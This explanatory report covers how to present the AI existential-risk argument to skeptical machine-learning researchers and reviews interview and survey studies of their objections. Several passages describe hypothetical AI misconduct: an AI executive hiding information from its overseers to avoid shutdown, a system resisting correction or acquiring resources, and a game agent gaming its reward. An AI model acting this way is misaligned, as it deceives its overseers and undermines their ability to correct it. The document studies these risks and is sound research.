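# Explaining AI risk arguments to skeptical machine-learning researchers

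## The AI risk argument in five premises, and who is asked to accept it

The conclusion of the AI risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity even though nobody wants it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote well-known versions of the argument. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under human control, have since presented it to machine-learning researchers in interviews, surveys and talks. In this report, the explainer is the person who presents the argument, and a skeptic is a machine-learning researcher who rejects or doubts at least one of its premises.

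A skeptic's objection may show that a premise is weak, that the explainer left something out, or that the explainer never clearly understood why one step supports the next. So the explainer should consider what each objection reveals about both the argument and their own grasp of it.

### Training, loss functions, objectives and agents

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers do not write the rules by which the model works. They choose a loss function, a formula that gives each output a number for how far it fell short, and they let a computer adjust the parameters until the average loss is low. For a model that labels photographs, the loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. This process is training, and its basic step is

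θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the average loss, ∇L(θ) for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small step size. The computer repeats the step a very large number of times. When a system learns by acting, as in a game, engineers usually supply a reward function instead, a score that training pushes up.

Explainers and skeptics are likely to misunderstand each other over the word "objective." Machine-learning researchers often use it to mean the loss or reward formula. In the risk argument, it usually means the outcome that the trained system works toward, which need not match the formula, since training only selects parameters that scored well. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes current machine learning as a search over systems that do well on some measure of behavior, while their makers neither directly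 control nor understand the systems' objectives. The formula may also differ from what the designers wanted. Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, illustrated this in a talk for computer scientists with a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to win the race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in a corner of the course, collecting bonuses.

An agent is, roughly, a system that acts toward an objective. Carlsmith more exactly defines an agentic planner as a system that makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. For example, a person who wants to go to New York buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. A photograph labeler just turns an input into an output, without planning.

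### The five premises

The explainers' scripts and the later surveys cover much the same ground but divide it differently. The five-part numbering here is a reconstruction from them, and no explainer used exactly this list:

1. Developers will build generally capable AI within a time that matters.
2. This AI will pursue goals that its designers did not intend.
3. It will have instrumental incentives to resist shutdown and gain resources, that is, reasons that arise because survival and resources help with almost any goal.
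4. Testing and oversight will not correct this in time.
5. The result will be catastrophic.

Much of the wording comes from 97 interviews with AI researchers in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates, who conducted them, asked three core questions, which match the first three premises. *Interview with cvgig* (2022), the published transcript of an interview with an anonymous computational neuroscientist, shows how Gates asked these questions in conversation.

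For premise 1, Gates begins in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the current wave of machine learning, and moves on to GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and do some coding. More money, talent and computing power might extend this progress to very general systems, or progress might stall first. The question is whether anyone will ever build a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", and when. In this interview, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the cognitive capacities to replace all current jobs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, instead asked 111 AI experts about AI that is better at research in science and engineering than the best human scientists. Someone could accept premise 1 under one definition and reject it under the other. The phrase "a time that matters" is also imprecise. Carlsmith picked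 2070 so that he and many readers could expect to see whether his claims come true, though he notes that the main arguments do not depend on a date.

Gates introduces premise 2 with the same imaginary executive, whose owner asks it to maximize profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Gates suggests that people are not very good at turning such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimize, then presents the interviewee with the claim that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous.

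Premise 3 is that a highly intelligent system will have reason to avoid being switched off or restricted in pursuing its goals, and that this is also dangerous. As the story continues, humans must approve the AI executive's large plans based on a one-page memo. The AI notices that certain information leads them to shut it off, which would make the profit less likely, so it leaves that information out, even though nobody built a wish to survive into it.

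That last phrase makes a "no" ambiguous. The researcher might doubt that the incentive would arise, or might accept that it would but doubt the danger. Separating premises 4 and 5 from the rest makes it possible to ask which they doubt.

Gates had no core question for premise 4, but the talk contains the reasoning. Engineers ordinarily fix a faulty system by trial and error, releasing it, finding the fault, repairing it and releasing it again. If the system already has a reason to prevent its own repair, developers may get only one attempt. Premise 4 depends on premise 3 but doesn't follow from it, because a system might have the incentive and still be too weak or too closely watched to act on it. For premise 5, the talk includes examples of what a general system could do, such as copy itself, earn money online, buy computing power and perhaps design a pandemic. It could cause harm without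 malice, as people do when they step on ants.

### How the premises join, and what follows when one fails

Each premise builds on the ones before it. Premise 1 is that a powerful AI system will exist, and premise 2 is that its goal will differ from what its designers wanted. Premise 3 is that the system will have a reason to keep people from correcting it, which turns an ordinary mistake into a conflict. Premises 4 and 5 concern whether people would lose that conflict and how much they would lose as a result.

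Carlsmith divides the same argument into six premises. The first is that capable planning systems will be feasible, and the second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third covers the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways, which the five-premise version splits into two premises. The last three are that the harm will exceed a trillion dollars, that it will extend to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilization.

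A skeptic who rejects any one of the five premises has blocked this argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans: intentional killing by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and deaths that no one intended. The first three are misuse, harm that people cause on purpose with AI, and they remain possible even if no AI system ever resists shutdown. The neuroscientist in Gates's interview, asked at the start about the risks of AI, named government surveillance and military targeting. Neither worry depends on premise 2 or 3, and neither is evidence against them.

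A person can find each of the five premises likely and still think the conclusion unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 70% each, it is about 17%.

Readers can easily forget to estimate each premise's probability "assuming that the earlier ones are true". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people judge a late step by their present picture of the world when they should imagine a world in which every earlier step has already happened. Carlsmith's probability of serious failures after release "goes up a lot" once he supposes that developers have strong incentives to build planning systems and that safe ones are much harder to build than tempting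 unsafe ones. A skeptic who thinks unintended goals are improbable, and therefore also assigns a low probability to failures of oversight, counts the same doubt twice.

The product also depends on how the argument is divided into steps. If each of the five steps is split in two and every half is again given 80%, the total falls from 33% to about 11%, even though the argument is the same. A consistent split would give each half about 89% and keep the total at 33%, but people are often reluctant to write down such high numbers. Using very few steps can make the total too high, since a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith multiplied 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to get about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, and a three-premise version in his appendix also comes to about 5%. He had tried to keep his figures consistent, so the match is only weak evidence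 that the division didn't distort the result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He also treats the product as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could occur even if one of his premises were false. Multiplying the premises helps locate disagreements, because two people whose totals differ can compare their figures step by step.

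### An unusual audience

People who come to an event about AI risk tend to be worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard put the probability of AI-caused extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, 1,321 AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The gap is very wide, though its exact size is uncertain because the surveys used different wording and answer formats and were more than two years apart. Five premises at 55% each multiply to about 5%, so a researcher could give the median answer without finding any single premise absurd. This comparison is loose because the survey question did not exclude misuse.

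Machine-learning researchers are also an unusual audience because they know how engineers build and train these systems, often better than the explainer does, but many have never encountered the safety literature that developed the argument. In Field's survey, no respondent was unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the safety literature's term for the idea behind premise 3, or had only heard of it. Among academics, 70% gave one of those answers. (The abstract says only 21% "had heard of" the term, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

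Researchers can have the idea without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The safety researchers in the sample, only about ten people, were in turn somewhat less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts than the rest. In *Interview with cvgig*, Gates has to ask what "wetware" is, and the neuroscientist explains computer chips whose circuits behave like the units of a neural network. A skeptic of this kind may object because the premise is new, or because it conflicts with something they know about training that the explainer does not.

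### Understanding the argument and believing it

Someone understands the argument if they can state each premise as its defenders mean it, explain how it supports the next, and say what would count against it. They believe the argument if they think its conclusion is probable enough to take seriously. A person can agree with every premise without understanding any of them, or understand all five and still give the conclusion a 1% probability.

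The neuroscientist comes somewhere in between. On premise 2, the neuroscientist says "I completely agree" and first gives a reason close to the one Gates has in mind, that somebody has to state the objective clearly however good the optimizer is. But the neuroscientist soon turns to a different difficulty, that a society or a corporation could never agree on the objective. Gates then has to separate the problem of aligning an AI system with many people from that of aligning it with even one. Premise 2 needs only the second. On premise 3, the neuroscientist calls profit a ridiculous objective for such a system, agrees that simple objectives go wrong at scale, and compares the case to images that small alterations cause a network to misread. This reply is about faults, whereas the system in the memo story works as built and conceals information because concealment serves its goal. On a survey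 form, the first answer would have been recorded as agreement, and the second might have been too.

The same doubt applies to explainers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, says that many ideas in the field are "not written down anywhere" and are found in people's heads and lunchtime conversation. An explainer who learned the argument that way may never have had to state all of it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze podcast guests' arguments about AI risk and found that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. It also found that opposing conclusions about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and causal claims, which made up about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements. The five premises are mostly claims of those kinds, so an explainer cannot expect to settle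 many objections by citing present facts.

Understanding also includes the other side's reasoning. An ideological Turing test checks for this by having a person answer as an opponent would while judges try to spot the imitation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one skeptical argument in numbered premises. The argument starts from the claim that AI can threaten human existence only because of human frailty. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the risk, and there are good independent reasons to reduce them. The conclusion is that AI takeover scenarios deserve few resources of their own. A skeptic could accept all five premises of the AI risk argument and still hold that the remedy lies with people and institutions, so an explainer who hears this as a denial of premise 3 or premise 5 has misunderstood it.

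## Interviews and surveys of machine-learning researchers

To learn which premises machine-learning researchers reject, an explainer has to present the argument to them and record their responses. Gates did this through interviews in early 2022. Later that year, Gates and a colleague asked a smaller group to rate texts about AI risk, and Field later turned objections from the interviews into a questionnaire. Each study has weaknesses that make its numbers less reliable.

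### Gates's 97 interviews

Gates spoke with each researcher over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Ninety-two of the 97 had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended. Gates describes them in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) as generally more senior people at particular organizations, whose opinions about safety seemed especially useful to hear. Most of the other 92 were early in their careers. The median age of all 97, estimated from graduation dates, was 30. The group included 38 doctoral students but only three full professors. Two-thirds worked only in academia, 57 worked in the United States, and 87 were men.

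The project page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 conference authors as "randomly selected", but this can only be true of the invitations. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded. At that rate, Gates must have invited more than 1,800 people to get 92 interviews. The email offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, so interest in AI safety probably had little effect on who replied. Gates thinks the sample leaned toward friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money. Such people may also be more likely than their colleagues to agree with an interviewer.

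The interview script in *Risks from advanced AI June 2022* (Gates, 2022) began with questions about what excited and worried the researcher most about AI, and what the world might look like in at least 50 years. The three core questions came next, in the order of premises 1 to 3, usually followed by questions about policy and colleagues. Gates also asked whether the researchers had heard of "AI safety", which 76% had, and of "AI alignment", which 41% had.

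This order makes the first answers valuable because people named their own worries before hearing Gates's explanation. Everything they said after the core questions was partly a response to that explanation. Some interviews ran so long on the first two core questions that they never reached the third. Few answers are missing as a result, since 96 people have a recorded answer on premise 1, 95 on premise 2 and 91 on premise 3.

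Gates also argued with the interviewees. For example, if someone said that people could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates often replied that a system as intelligent as a human might expect this and prepare for it. Such exchanges, which a questionnaire doesn't allow, often bring out a second objection behind the first. But they also make the answers depend on how well Gates argued and how willing each person was to keep disagreeing with a polite interviewer.

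### How the conversations became counts

To count the answers, an assistant read the transcripts and tagged recurring replies with short labels. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check every tag. Both could see whose answers they were tagging and knew what the study was about. One of the most common tags, for the idea that ordinary progress in AI will solve the alignment problem, covered a very mixed set of remarks.

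Interviewees could also receive contradictory tags, because many changed their answer as they talked. The summary figures count anyone who called an argument valid at any point as having accepted it. Of the 95 people who answered on premise 2, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Because the 55 includes everyone who said both, it is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of settled opinion.

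Comparisons between subfields are even less reliable. The taggers labeled each person's area of AI twice, once from the interview and once from the person's website and Google Scholar page, and the two labels often differed. The share of deep-learning researchers who never accepted the argument for premise 2 was 55% using the interview labels and 35% using the web-page labels. The group labeled from interviews had only about ten people.

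Gates also defined "AGI" only loosely, so two people who gave the same date might have had different systems in mind.

Gates also left out some questions on purpose, including whether the person would consider working on alignment. Gates was less likely to ask this of people who thought that AGI would never happen or that the arguments were invalid, because it might frustrate them. Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 showed some interest, but the share among all 97 would probably have been lower.

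### What changed after the interviews

In late July 2022, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to do anything new at work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported doing something new at work because of it. Gates did not contact the other 11 interviewees again because they had already agreed to the publication of their transcripts.

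Missing answers are a minor problem because so many researchers replied. The question's wording is a larger problem, because researchers were not asked which beliefs had changed or in what direction. A researcher who became more certain that the argument was wrong could truthfully answer yes. Of those who had accepted the argument for premise 2, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of everyone else. The study also had no comparison group of researchers who had spent an hour talking about something else.

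Gates asked some interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation. Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports answers from 58 people, of whom 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. However, Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, and asked explicitly only in later interviews. If none of the other 39 had changed their mind, the share among all 97 interviewees would be 25%.

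People who said yes during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a rank correlation of 0.49. But of the 19 people who had said no and answered the later email, 7 also reported a lasting effect. They may have changed their minds after the interview, or they may have learned an argument they still rejected and counted that as an effect on their beliefs. The email included no request to explain the argument, so the replies don't measure how well people understood it.

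Stated interest was a poor predictor of later behavior. None of the 12 people who reported a new action at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Each had either said no or had no recorded answer.

The interviews are out of date as evidence of what researchers believe. They ended almost nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and before several large models of April and May 2022 that Gates thought strengthened the case for premise 1. Russia also invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and some interviewees brought up the war, which may have made other dangers seem more pressing than AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey, in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that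 existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. However, someone can accept all five premises and still name a different worry first, so this result does not replace Gates's questions. The interviews remain useful as a record of objections, most of which do not depend on when they were raised.

### Which explanations researchers preferred

In a pilot study published in December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tried texts and recorded talks instead of conversation. They showed eight introductions to AI safety to randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The same people went through all eight in a set order, as part of a longer survey.

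A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first on all three scales. Gates's talk and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, came next in the combined ranking, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment research ranked lower. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning was near the bottom, and a recorded talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI was last.

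In their comments, the raters said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and asked for "realistic" rather than "speculative" material. Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical texts written for them by other machine-learning researchers.

The ratings fit this conclusion, but they could also have a simpler explanation, since the eight pieces made different claims. The selection from Steinhardt's posts barely discussed alignment and did not explicitly claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A researcher could agree with all of it and still reject most of the five premises. Carlsmith argued for the conclusion those premises support. His low rating might therefore reflect the style of his talk, his standing among machine-learning researchers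 or what he was claiming, and comparing whole texts can't separate these explanations. An experiment could separate them by giving different readers the same text under different authors' names, or the same argument with and without its conclusion. The raters also knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have affected how they rated Gates's talk, although Gates found them quite willing to criticize it.

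The separate scales are more useful than the overall ranking. The raters found Cotra's essay about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's, but they agreed with it less. This is some evidence that researchers can learn from an argument without accepting it. It is weak evidence about understanding, though, because a reader can find a text informative without being able to explain how one premise supports the next.

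### Field's survey

Field sent his questionnaire to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had written NeurIPS papers. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. He reports that 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, with the rest in other work. These percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111. The average ratings for the safety researchers all fit a group of seven, so any comparison with them is probably based on about seven people.

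The respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then read a short text and rated the statements again. The table's middle column matches the statements to the five premises, which Field did not do himself.

| Statement, shortened | What it bears on | Field's cluster |
|---|---|---|
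| AGI is too far away to worry about | Premise 1 | Neither |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | Premise 1 | Neither |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | Premises 2 and 3 | Controllable tool |
| Drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | Premise 3 | Uncontrollable agent |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Premise 4 | Controllable tool |
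| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | The conclusion | Controllable tool |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | The conclusion | Uncontrollable agent |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | No premise | Neither |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | No premise | Neither |

None of the nine statements addresses whether an AI system's goals will differ from the ones its designers intended. Someone who expects AI to have goals and expects designers to get them right rejects premise 2, but cannot express that by agreeing or disagreeing with any of the statements. The statement about catastrophic risks in general does not mention loss of control. Someone who worries only about misuse can agree with it, so the 77% who agreed did not necessarily accept the risk argument.

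Field took the nine statements from Gates's interviews, so the two studies are not independent. He had Claude, a language model, extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the transcripts, then rewrote the nine most prominent as statements. Field's respondents were mostly different people, so his percentages are new evidence about how many researchers hold a view. But finding the same objections in both studies does not confirm that they are the most important ones, because Field asked only about objections that researchers had raised in Gates's interviews. His list would miss any objection that arose after 2022.

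### Two clusters of beliefs

Field describes two worldviews. Respondents with the first saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can turn off, and they thought the warnings were exaggerated. They tended to want AGI sooner and to know fewer safety terms. Respondents with the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, and they thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This view was more common among people who worked on AI safety or knew its literature.

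He found the clusters by correlating the answers to each pair of statements and drawing a network of the links, leaving out correlations weaker than 0.25. The network shows which beliefs tend to go together, but not that researchers fall into two groups, since the same correlations would appear if their views were spread evenly from very relaxed to very worried. Many people must hold beliefs from both clusters. If 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

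Someone explaining AI risk who sorts skeptics into the "tool" camp can easily attribute beliefs to them that they don't hold. For example, a researcher who thinks people can always turn an AI system off may still expect it to have goals.

### Does unfamiliarity explain skepticism?

Many respondents did not know instrumental convergence or other safety terms. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The least worried respondents tended to know these terms least. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises.

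The relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. The first group has only about 23 people, so the gap amounts to about three of them. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of those familiar with the term agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

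A correlation also doesn't show which came first. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and they pick up its vocabulary as they do. Safety researchers know the terms because of their work, and may have chosen that work for the same reasons they are worried. Even seven safety researchers can strengthen a correlation in a sample this size.

Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name, even in ordinary machine learning. Empirical risk minimization is the formal name for training a model to a low average loss on its examples. Yet 43% of the respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, though presumably many of them had trained models this way.

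Gates explained the argument to all interviewees before asking for their opinions. Of the 55 people who called it valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Among all interviewees, slightly more than half of those who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument at some point, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who knew the term. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, the gap in accepting premise 2 should have been much larger. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* likewise finds only a weak link between having heard of AI safety or alignment and sympathy for the arguments. Gates's explanation may have removed the newcomers' unfamiliarity, in which case the small gap is what Field's account predicts. But about 40 people never accepted premise 2 even after hearing the explanation, so a lack of exposure can't be the whole reason for their skepticism.

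Field's reading experiment assigned texts at random, so it could in principle test their effects more directly. Each respondent read Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario of rapid AI progress, or a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI. The *WIRED* article was the baseline because it did not mention AGI or existential risk. Readers rated Russell's piece most favorably. Respondents were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the changes were too small and uncertain to show that any text had an effect.

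This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it is not strong evidence against it either. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of one point, two groups of 22 would have to differ by more than 0.8 points on the five-point scale for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few short readings have so large an effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, which is hardly enough to make someone familiar with a field. A better test would teach one group a specific idea, such as the reason a system might avoid shutdown, check that they could explain it, and then compare their opinions with those of a group that had learned something else.

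Some of the written comments suggest disagreement more than unfamiliarity. Field asked people what they found implausible in the text they had read. One respondent objected to extrapolating a trend from a set of data points, because the same reasoning applied to Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would imply that transistors eventually become impossibly small. This respondent had just read the argument and was disputing the evidence for premise 1.

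## How explaining an argument reveals what it leaves unsaid

A listener who disputes a step, as the respondent did with the comparison to Moore's law, may also teach the explainer something about the argument. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, describes this happening to him as a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen. He counts between 100 and 200 conversations, including short chats, talks and two events where he presented a poster that invited questions. Most of his listeners were doctoral students, and a handful were professors. Sometimes they noticed that he had skipped a step, and sometimes they asked a question he couldn't answer until he had thought for longer or gone back to the literature. He believes this made both his explanation and his understanding much better.

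Gates had a similar experience. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates advises anyone who might continue the project to know the arguments well, and adds, "I also learned a lot about gaps in my models through these interviews". Neither Gates nor Hobbhahn lists the gaps, and both judge their own progress from memory. Their accounts are evidence that questions can make an explainer re-examine the argument, but they don't show how often something important is missing.

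In the comments under Hobbhahn's post, a reader quoted the claim that language models already had internet access and permission to act on millions of machines, and asked for a source. Hobbhahn named Adept, a company that seemed to be working on this, and WebGPT, a language model with internet access. He then agreed that the claim was not accurate yet and was "probably an overstatement". His examples would have supported the weaker claim that developers had begun to connect language models to the internet.

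When someone explains an argument, the listener may ask why one step follows from another. The explainer may know the answer but not have said it. Or they may discover that they relied on an unstated premise, which they must now defend or give up. The step itself may also be false, as Hobbhahn found.

### From convincing to explaining

At first, Hobbhahn tried to convince people that AI safety matters a lot and that they should consider working on it. Later, he tried only to explain why some people believe it matters. He changed his approach for two reasons. Most conversations had felt like failures, since people rarely change their lives after a single discussion. Trying to convince people had also made him less willing to engage with questions and criticism, because he was assuming his belief was correct when it was just his "best working hypothesis".

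An explainer who wants agreement has a reason to get past a difficult question quickly, for example by offering a different argument for the same conclusion. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six distinct arguments, which its author previously thought were aspects of one idea. A person can believe any one of them without the others, although the author admits that the categories are subjective and overlap. An explainer who switches arguments whenever a listener questions a step will not find out whether the step was sound. Someone who is only explaining what others believe can admit to not knowing why those people believe it, and then find out.

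Hobbhahn still expects most academics to agree that AI safety is a relevant problem after a "half-decent" explanation. This expectation can also hide gaps in the argument, because the explainer will tend to blame lasting disagreement on a poor explanation and may never check the argument for flaws. It is hard to know how much the change of aim helped. He says his conversations became more fruitful over about three years, but in that time he also gained practice, became a doctoral student and could point to more capable AI systems.

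### Why people overrate what they can explain

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each one works. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the procedure, participants claimed less understanding after explaining than before.

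Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. Other researchers have since found this illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices. One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. Something similar could happen with an argument. An explainer may know that premise 3 ends with an AI system resisting shutdown, and when to bring it up, without being able to say how training would produce such a system.

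The kind of explanation seems to matter. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes an abstract by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, who asked people to explain in detail how a policy would work. This reduced people's illusion that they understood the policy and moderated their attitudes. Asking people to list their reasons for preferring a policy had neither effect. If the same is true of AI risk, an explainer who answers "why does that follow?" with further reasons to worry will probably learn little about that step.

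But a loss of confidence doesn't show where the gap is. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 online participants. In the second, people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, then rated all six again. Their average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the device they had explained and from 3.47 to 3.03 for the other five. Ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, among participants who only copied out a description of a room. So about half of the drop occurred without any explaining, perhaps because people reconsider when they rate themselves a second time. The pattern was the same in the third experiment, which combined devices, natural phenomena and economic questions.

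Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, had people rate their understanding of twelve devices and explain six of them. Confidence fell for the devices they explained, and fell even further for those they did not. In a second experiment, part of the drop lasted for a week. Wilson raises regression to the mean as another possible cause, since people who rate themselves unusually high the first time tend to give more ordinary ratings the second time. This could explain why some individual ratings fall, but would not by itself lower the average for a whole group.

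An explainer may therefore leave a conversation less sure of the whole argument without having found anything wrong with it. To know that they have found a gap, they need to name the missing claim. These experiments tested people's understanding of zippers, earthquakes and policies rather than arguments about AI. The illusion probably extends to a statement such as "this kind of training will produce that kind of goal", because it is also about a mechanism.

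Technical terms can hide gaps in an explanation from listeners. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Participants found circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain, more satisfying when they contained jargon, even if the words were invented. They assumed that the jargon filled the gap. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. "Instrumental convergence" could mislead listeners in the same way if the explainer uses the term instead of giving the reasoning behind it. The explainer might also miss the gap, especially after learning the term from someone they trust, though Cruz and Lombrozo did not study people who already used the jargon.

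### Premises that speakers leave out

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. In a common everyday example, someone who says "It's raining, so take an umbrella" assumes that the listener is going outside and would rather stay dry. The speaker can leave these premises out because nobody disputes them. Someone explaining an AI risk argument may leave out a premise because it seems just as obvious to them, while the listener thinks it is false.

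Koçak and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They had language models summarize what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI in episodes 1 to 493 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between 2018 and 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately extracted each guest's conclusions, the premises for each conclusion and the links between them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their results and produced the final version. On the assumption that each guest intended a coherent argument, the models added any premise that the argument needed but the guest had not stated. The process produced 1,943 conclusions. The share of premises that guests left implicit varied greatly by type.

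| Type of premise | What it claims | Share that was implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or desirable | 42.5% |
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | 39.7% |
| Causal | One thing causes or prevents another | 32.3% |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 4.9% |

Although 76% of conclusions had at least one implicit premise, speakers may still have stated most of their premises. Arguments typically had about five premises, and if speakers left out each one with a probability of one in four, about 76% of five-premise arguments would be missing at least one. The differences between premise types are more useful to someone explaining an argument. Guests nearly always stated their forecasts but often left out the causal claims behind them. Factual premises were the most common type overall, but implicit causal premises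 outnumbered implicit factual ones by about five to two.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, partly because this would be equivalent to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Even so, this shows only that nobody has succeeded so far. To show that guaranteed control is impossible, he needs other premises, such as his claim that formal verification, which checks software mathematically, can never give complete certainty.

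Skeptics also leave premises out. In his case against arguments for existential risk, the investor Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models added the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, which is what a worried listener would question. They labeled this premise factual, but it depends on a standard for what counts as extraordinary, so the types of premise are not always clear-cut.

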